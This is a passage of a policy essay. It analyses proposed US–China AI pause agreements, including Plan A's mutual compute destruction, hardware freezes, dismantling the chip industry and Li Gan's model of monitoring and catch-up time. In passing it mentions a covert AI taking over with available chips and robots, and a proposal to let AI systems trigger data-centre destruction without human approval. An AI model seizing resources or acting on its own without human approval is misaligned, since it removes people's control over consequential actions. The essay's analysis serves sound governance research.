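Plan A proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would build nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without attacking its homeland. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the rival to keep running. If China detected that the United States had broken the deal, it would withhold permission and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the aim is to return to roughly the position before the deal, since only the chips built after it would be lost.

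Each country keeps a reserve of chips in storage for that purpose. According to Forethought's essay, the reserve matches countries' stocks before the deal, of which the United States had 80 per cent, China 8 per cent and the rest of the world 12 per cent. If the destruction worked, the 2040 breakout time would go from 14 hours back to roughly a year, or less if the violator had kept copies of its improved algorithms and weights.

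The whole response, from detection to effect, must still finish before the breakout does. A 12-day response, which would be very fast for two governments, would be just quick enough in 2033 but about twenty times too slow in 2040. By then, even the MIRI draft's six-day inspections would come long after the breakout had ended.

Davidson's first of three doubts about whether the scheme could work that fast concerns detection. A violator would try to defeat the monitoring before it began, and by the 2030s it could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses. He suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse such work, but acknowledges that people improving the monitoring would need the same kind of help. Kokotajlo's side is more optimistic, and the 80,000 Hours summary puts the initial monitoring hardware at under $10 billion, adding 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.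 But the equipment is not ready. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* notes that the plan's own assessment lists core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule.

Davidson also doubts that a rival could destroy the chips quickly enough. A government that had planned its violation might be ready to defend its data centres and might have disabled the shutdown mechanism beforehand. He suggests banning each country from having any military presence in the region around its own data centres. The problem becomes harder once a third power can break out. If some European data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, neither country could stop a European breakout by itself. The United States would be relying on China for part of its security, and China and Europe together could start a breakout that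 the United States could not stop.

Davidson's most serious doubt is whether a government would enforce Plan A. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return, and the same fear would discourage a government from enforcing the plan. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could join the race and keep them. The destruction would have to include chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by the mid-2030s might be most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and the companies facing this loss would lobby much harder.

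China would have a further reason to hesitate, because enforcing the deal would return it to a distant second place. In 2040 it would have more than half as many working chips as America, but its reserve would be only a tenth the size of America's. The scheme therefore works only if both governments remain convinced, through every change of leader, that a fast intelligence explosion is worse than losing their data centres. Davidson suggests letting very reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

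In the exchange with the AI Futures Project, the blogger 1a3orn raises the problem of false or dishonest alarms. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a panel of experts who disagree. A government could also use its power over the other's chips for unrelated reasons, for instance because its own economy depended less on chips. 1a3orn asks whether the plan amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and criticises it for having no procedure to settle disputes before they lead to destruction.

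Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better one. He argued that even without a better structure, open research combined with mutual destruction would be much better than the present, when nobody can check or stop anyone. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin sees a different advantage in mutual destruction. Whoever triggers it loses their own computing power too, so no government can use it to cut off others while exempting itself.

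These replies give reasons to prefer Plan A to an open race, but they do not make the destruction faster or more certain. A deal that offers days of warning needs the destruction to be fast and certain.

### Freezing hardware and letting software advance

Davidson leans towards the reverse of Plan A. Governments would ban new chips and chip factories, then let AI improve slowly through better software. A violator can change its software in days but needs years to build chips, so it makes sense to use up the software improvements under supervision and keep chips scarce.

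Freezing the stock of chips would slow the loss of warning time but not stop it while software improves. As a rough comparison, suppose governments kept the 2030 stock of chips but allowed software to become 1.5 times as efficient each year. After ten years, software would be 58 times as efficient. If this gain sped up research as much as the same increase in chips would, an explosion that took a year in 2030 would take about three weeks in 2040, compared with 14 hours under Plan A. Three weeks is still short, and AI would have advanced less in the meantime.

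Hidden projects are the main weakness of this approach, because software can leak to them from legal projects. Davidson would improve security at the legal projects and design their software to run badly on the chips a hidden project is likely to have. He would also favour *scale-dependent* algorithms, which help large training runs much more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to describe a method that makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

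That would frustrate a small group but probably not a government. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents could perform 10^25 FLOP in under five hours, and 10,000 could do it in a month. Scale-dependence protects against a hidden project only if the benefits appear at scales the project cannot reach, so it works best when inspectors have already found most of the chips.

A commenter on the Forethought essay thought the alternative was worse than Plan A. Software progress is hard to predict, and a single discovery, such as a system that learns from far fewer examples, could push AI well past the permitted level. Governments would also have to agree on which research to allow, the same problem that 1a3orn finds in Plan A.

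Davidson is not sure which approach is safer, but he argues for starting with software because a mistake would be easier to correct. If governments freeze hardware and later find that they cannot align the new software, they can still build more chips, although that takes time. If they build the chips first and then find that they cannot detect or stop a violation, they have to destroy expensive data centres. His argument seems right, because owners would fight much harder to keep chips that are already earning money than to prevent a limit on future chips.

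The AI Futures Project takes the idea seriously. Larsen (2026) cites Davidson's objection in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work published the day after the scenario. Larsen proposes studying a version that limits computing power more than algorithms, and thinks it would be easier to enforce.

### Dismantling the chip industry

A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion wanted to go much further and have both sides destroy a large share of their AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Both sides would also disperse the teams who know how to build that equipment. The participant estimated that if the deal then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading AIs again. Governments could use those years to repair the agreement.

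This makes the set-up time s in the formula for the national limit longer than any proposed warning period. The guarantee no longer depends on a fast response or on a government's willingness to wreck its own economy in a crisis, because the destruction happens at the start, while both sides still support the deal.

But chips that were hidden would not have to be rebuilt. One commenter in the discussion imagined that in 2040, with talks on restarting AI still dragging on, a covert project had made its algorithms ten or a hundred times as efficient and was a few years from automating AI research. The proposal's author thought spies would probably expose the project first, and added that even if it succeeded, its AI would have few chips and robots to take over. Under Plan A, the same AI could seize and use a few per cent of an enormous legal stock of them.

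In the discussion, the proposal's author first guessed that dismantling the industry would cause at most twice the financial loss of Plan A, then revised the estimate, saying Plan A's initial market crash would be 30 to 50 per cent as large as the one caused by dismantling. Another participant thought this understated the difference, because Plan A allows rapid growth during the 2030s, while dismantling might delay it for a century.

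| Agreement | Breakout time on declared chips | Effect on hidden projects |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Falls from about a year to days or hours by 2040 | They fall further behind the legal projects, but can use published methods |
| Hardware frozen, software advances slowly | Falls more slowly, as permitted software improves | They gain from every leak |
| Chip industry dismantled | 10 to 20 years at first, less if algorithms improve | They may become the fastest projects in the world |

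The times in the first two rows assume an explosion that would take a year in 2030. Freezing hardware is better than Plan A for guaranteeing a warning period, and dismantling the industry is best if inspectors can find the hidden chips. Plan A's advantage is that it keeps legal AI well ahead of anything a government could build in secret.

### How to divide the chips between countries

A warning period limits the fastest possible violator but does not determine how many chips every other country may have. Suppose, in the running example, that the United States has a private model covering 80 per cent of the distance to a dangerous system, while China has only an open model covering 60 per cent. All three rules in the table guarantee at least a year of warning.

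| Rule | United States (H100-equivalents) | China | American breakout time | Chinese breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stocks | 7,900 | 7,900 | 1 year | 2 years |
| Existing shares | 7,900 | 1,100 | 1 year | 14 years |
| Equal breakout times | 7,900 | 15,800 | 1 year | 1 year |

Giving the United States and China equal stocks of chips would be the easiest rule to explain and check, but the United States would lose most of its lead. Keeping existing shares, about 72 per cent American and 10 per cent Chinese, would preserve that lead in a treaty, which gives China little reason to sign. Setting equal breakout times would treat the two countries' security alike, but it would give more chips to whichever is behind. Each side would also have to reveal how good its private models are, and the United States would gain by understating its head start. If inspectors suspected China of hiding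 10,000 chips, China's declared allowance would fall to 5,800 even if it denied having them.

Plan A mixes these principles. In 2040 the United States holds 35 per cent of the working stock, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45 per cent, while the reserve keeps the old shares of 80, 8 and 12 per cent. China is much closer to equality with the United States while the deal lasts, but loses that gain if the deal ends in mutual destruction. If research speed follows the group's estimate, China's breakout would take about one and a half times as long as America's with the working stock and five times as long with the reserve.

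Growth makes this redistribution easier because the United States can accept a smaller share without giving up any chips. If the total number of chips rises 10,000-fold and the shares move from the old to the new, the United States ends up with about 4,400 times as many chips as it started with and China with 25,000 times as many, even though America's share falls by more than half. With a small fixed stock, the countries would have to decide who destroys more chips in order to move towards equality.

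According to the plan, China would accept because it is behind and an enforced tie would help it. 1a3orn is less sure that China would accept, citing its lead in robots, batteries and electricity and doubting that its leaders expect to lose. Some reactions collected by Zvi Mowshowitz suggest that China will refuse any deal that leaves it behind, while the United States will insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz thinks there may then be no terms that both would accept, but he adds that many treaties looked impossible until governments wanted them badly enough.

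Davidson worries about the opposite outcome. Under Plan A, China would nearly catch up in chips and gain every published algorithm. If the deal then failed and nobody destroyed anything, China might win the race through its industrial strength. He still thinks the plan reduces the danger from AI itself by much more than it raises the risk of China winning, but he would like a version that keeps the balance of power closer to today's.

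A division that both sides accept may still become unbalanced. *Introducing Plan A* calculates that if AI let the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. The scenario therefore limits growth as well, and 80,000 Hours describes a cap-and-trade system that limits computing power to one doubling a year. Countries can buy and sell allowances under such a system, but an agreement built on a warning period could let each country buy only up to its own ceiling.

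## Li Gan's model of response time during a pause

Davidson's figures describe a deal that has already collapsed, while the economist Li Gan, of Texas A&M University, looks at one that both sides still appear to be keeping. Gan's mathematical model, from November 2026, considers two countries that stop improving their AI but go on installing chips. In the model, each month of the pause shortens the time that either country would have to react if the other secretly started improving its AI again.

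### The leader, the follower and the gap

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower whose AI is six months behind. When both pause, they stop trying to make their AI more capable but continue their safety research and keep adding chips, so that each country's computing power doubles every six months. The follower may then restart its capability research in secret. Gan calculates how long the follower would need to catch up with the leader, whose AI does not improve until someone raises the alarm.

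This catch-up time is not a breakout time, because it ends when the rival passes the leader's frozen AI, which may itself be safe. The leader then loses its strategic position, because its rival has the better AI.

The follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, and it copies the leader by learning from the leader's models and methods. Copying brings in less as the follower gets closer, since there is less left to copy, so Gan assumes that it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, the catch-up time is

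**T\* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ**

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is how many times faster copying is at the start than the follower's own research. The formula includes a natural logarithm, ln, because copying slows as the gap closes.

Suppose the leader stops when the gap is 100 points, copying closes 13.2 per cent of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. The follower at first gains 16.6 points a month, a pace that would close the gap in six months. But copying slows as the gap shrinks, adding 6.6 points a month when half the gap is left and 1.3 when a tenth is left. In this example u is about 3.9, so the follower takes ln(4.9) ÷ 0.132, or 12 months, to catch up, twice as long as the leader's six-month lead suggests.

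In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up as it gains chips and better AI. Gan adjusts the inputs so that catching up still takes 12 months at the start of the pause. With these inputs, copying closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and provides 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

### How growing stocks of chips shorten the time

During the pause, the gap and the speed of copying stay the same, but the follower's own research speeds up because the follower has more chips to run experiments on. Gan assumes a research exponent of 0.5, so four times as many chips make research twice as fast.

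| Months into the pause | Chips (start = 1) | Speed of own research (start = 1) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 8 | 2.8 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 16 | 4 | 5.74 |

After two years, the follower can do its own research four times as fast, but its catch-up time has only halved, because much of its progress still comes from copying.

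An inspection deadline that was adequate on the first day of the pause can therefore become useless later. Suppose the two governments agree that inspectors must detect any violation within a year. If the follower starts cheating twelve months into the pause and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower caught up with the leader more than a month before the discovery.

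### What each country would pay for monitoring

Better monitoring can make up for a shorter window, but it costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the agreement is worth. To find that limit, Gan assigns each country a payoff, in arbitrary units, for each way the pause could go.

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
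| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other breaks out | 0.6 |

These payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling advanced AI and the cost of development. They assume a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race.

Without monitoring, each country would cheat, because undetected cheating is worth 3.2 to it and keeping the agreement is worth 2.5. If inspectors find the violation in time, the other country restarts its own research, since racing is better for it than waiting, and the cheater ends up in a race worth only 1.0. When the chance of a timely finding is 32 per cent, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as keeping the agreement, and at any higher chance it is worth less.

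With a window of 12 months, a 32 per cent chance requires monitoring good enough to expose a continuing violation after 31 months on average, or 0.032 findings a month. A window half as long requires twice the rate:

**findings needed per month = 0.383 ÷ response window in months**

Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 times the monthly rate of findings, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The two conditions meet when the window is 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or 6.89 months using unrounded figures. In the main example, the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months when the pause has lasted 18.9 months.

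After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would not think the monitoring worthwhile. At month 24, for instance, enough monitoring would reduce each country's payoff from cooperation by 1.8, to 0.7, which is less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
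| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Responding takes one month after a finding | 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The model stops at 31.8 because the planned pause lasts 36 months, and a follower that began cheating any later would not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

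Slow government responses do more damage than readers may infer from the table. If six months passed between detection and effect, as in the earlier warning-period example, the follower's catch-up time would have to be at least 12.89 months, so the agreement would not work even on its first day.

Shared safety research makes the pause itself less dangerous. In the main example, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. An agreement could require it to match the leader's safety research while both keep the pause. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause by about a third, which raises the payoff of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research adds more than 27 per cent to the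 cost of monitoring.

Gan's model assumes a doubling in chips every six months, or fourfold growth each year. That is on the fast side, since computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. With the slower growth, the last workable month under the simple formula would come seven or eight months later. But if AI agents do the research, the model's rate may be about right, because capacity for running them has grown faster.

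During Plan A's five-year pause, chips grow by only 26 to 100 per cent a year. Under the simple formula, with the other inputs unchanged, the window would stay above 6.89 months for just under three years at the faster rate and about eight years at the slower one.

### Why similar rivals have less time

A follower that depends on copying slows down as it approaches the leader, while one that does its own research doesn't slow down and gets faster with every new chip. The table compares the follower in the main example with one that has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing. Both start six months behind.

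| Follower | Catch-up time at the start (months) | After 12 months | After 24 months | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly copies the leader | 12.0 | 8.61 | 5.74 | 18.9 |
| Has equal computing power and copies nothing | 4.4 | 2.37 | 1.22 | Never works |

Deterring the second follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring from the first day, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the necessary window would fall to 3.45 months and an agreement could at least begin.

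When two countries have equally capable AI, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead, so Gan asks how large a lead would have to be before it mattered. If a cheater needed to make as much progress as an unrestrained country makes in the first 12 months, the agreement would work until month 12.4. If six months' worth were enough, the agreement would never work. Defining the warning period as the time left until a country reaches a dangerous capability avoids this problem, because two equal countries can both be a year away from that capability.

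The United States and China resemble the main example in capability, but less so in computing power. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The follower in the model does its own research only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would allow. China has about 14 per cent as much computing power as the United States, according to the estimates given earlier.

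If China used its chips as productively as the United States does, its own research would run at about 37 per cent of the American speed. That speed falls between those in two other cases in the paper, in which the agreement stops working at months 2.5 and 8. The comparison is crude, because it compares whole countries and Chinese laboratories may get less out of each chip, but it suggests that 18.9 months is optimistic for these two countries. Plan A would shorten the window further by raising China's stock of chips to more than half of America's.

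### Deterring a violation and preventing one

In this model, monitoring works if cheating would leave the follower worse off on average. When monitoring is just good enough to deter the follower, a follower that cheats anyway still succeeds about 68 per cent of the time. A government that wanted control of AI more than Gan assumes, or that doubted the inspectors' ability, might well cheat.

Preventing a violation is much more expensive than deterring one. To keep a secret attempt's chance of success below 10 per cent at the start of the pause, monitoring would have to produce 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate needed for deterrence. This would cost each country 5.2, but each gains only 1.5 from cooperating. Even if both paid as much as they were willing to, a secret attempt would succeed about half the time. The cost of monitoring would have to fall by more than 70 per cent before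 they would pay for the 10 per cent standard.

A warning period has the more demanding purpose of leaving time to stop a violator who has not been deterred. Negotiators would be misusing the 6.89-month figure if they treated it as a safe minimum.

Deterrence also requires a believable threat to restart, and the threat may not be believable if racing is very dangerous. In the scenario behind the model, a full-speed race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. When the payoffs include that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. Davidson has the same doubt about whether governments would enforce Plan A.

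Milder risks cause the opposite problem. If unrestrained development has a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. The main example lasts 18.9 months partly because its risks lie between these two cases.

### What the model implies for national limits

Gan does not propose limits on chips, but the calculations below use the model's simple formula to infer how such limits should change. The window shrinks because the follower's research speeds up. If algorithms did not improve and both countries froze their stocks of chips, the follower's research would not speed up, and the catch-up time would stay at 12 months throughout the pause.

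Even with chip stocks frozen, better algorithms would make the catch-up time start shrinking again. Suppose doubling algorithmic efficiency helps research as much as doubling the number of chips. If efficiency tripled each year, the catch-up time would fall to about 8.9 months after one year and 6.3 after two, almost as fast as in the main example. If efficiency rose by only 20 per cent a year, the catch-up time would take more than ten years to fall to 6.89 months. To keep it at 12 months, the stock of chips would have to fall as fast as efficiency rose, which is the schedule of falling limits described earlier.

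Lengthening the window is harder than keeping it constant. Extending it from 12 months to 24 would require the follower's own research to be nearly six times slower. With a research exponent of 0.5, the follower would have to give up about 97 per cent of its chips. The earlier calculation for the same exponent gave a cut of only three-quarters, but it left out copying, which a chip limit does not slow down.

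Better security at the leader's laboratories could replace some of those cuts. In the full model, halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which would take a 44 per cent cut in its chips, adds 1.5 months. Plan A's requirement to publish research would probably shorten the catch-up time, since it gives the follower more to copy.

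### How far to trust the dates

The finding that the window shrinks is more certain than the dates. The window shrinks whenever the follower does some research of its own and has more chips to do it with, whatever the two governments' payoffs are. The result also holds when Gan doubles the time that unrestrained development takes, from 18 months to 36, which moves the last workable month only from 18.9 to 19.1.

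The model's starting catch-up time of 12 months is an input taken from Lifland and colleagues, who estimated the American lead at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. They developed their proposals in less than a week and offered some of their other figures, including the 18-month period, only as examples. The model calculates how the catch-up time shrinks from 12 months, but an error in that starting figure would carry over into every later one.

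The payoffs have even less evidence behind them. Gan writes that there is no evidence to base the values of survival and control on, and small changes to them affect the results. If the leader expected to win 55 per cent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the agreement would stop working at month 10.8.

The leader might cheat too. Gan sets the follower's time to respond at 12 months for the whole pause rather than calculating it. But the leader also gains chips. If its breakout became decisive after as much progress as it would normally make in 12 months, the follower's time to respond would shrink faster than the leader's, and the last workable month would be 12.4.

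A more basic difficulty is that the follower's breakout does not win the race in the model's main example. A follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but then it has nobody to copy and does its own research at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed. The leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. Losing the window is therefore serious only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead, and it has little reason to cheat if all that counts is reaching the final milestone first.

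The model also simplifies monitoring by making every finding true and public, so nobody has to deal with a false alarm or persuade a doubtful government. Each decision to continue the pause is independent of the others, although Gan notes that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier. Even when monitoring deters cheating, both countries might still race because each expects the other to.

The companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) takes a more favourable view of chip growth during a pause than Davidson does. A laboratory that pauses and learns nothing still restarts with more chips, so it spends less time at each later, more dangerous stage. In the paper's main example, this lowers the overall risk if the pause begins before month 12.8 and raises it if the pause begins later. The result assumes that doubling the speed through a stage doubles the danger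 per month, so the stage's total danger stays the same. If speed is more dangerous than that, the extra chips could add to the risk, as Davidson fears.
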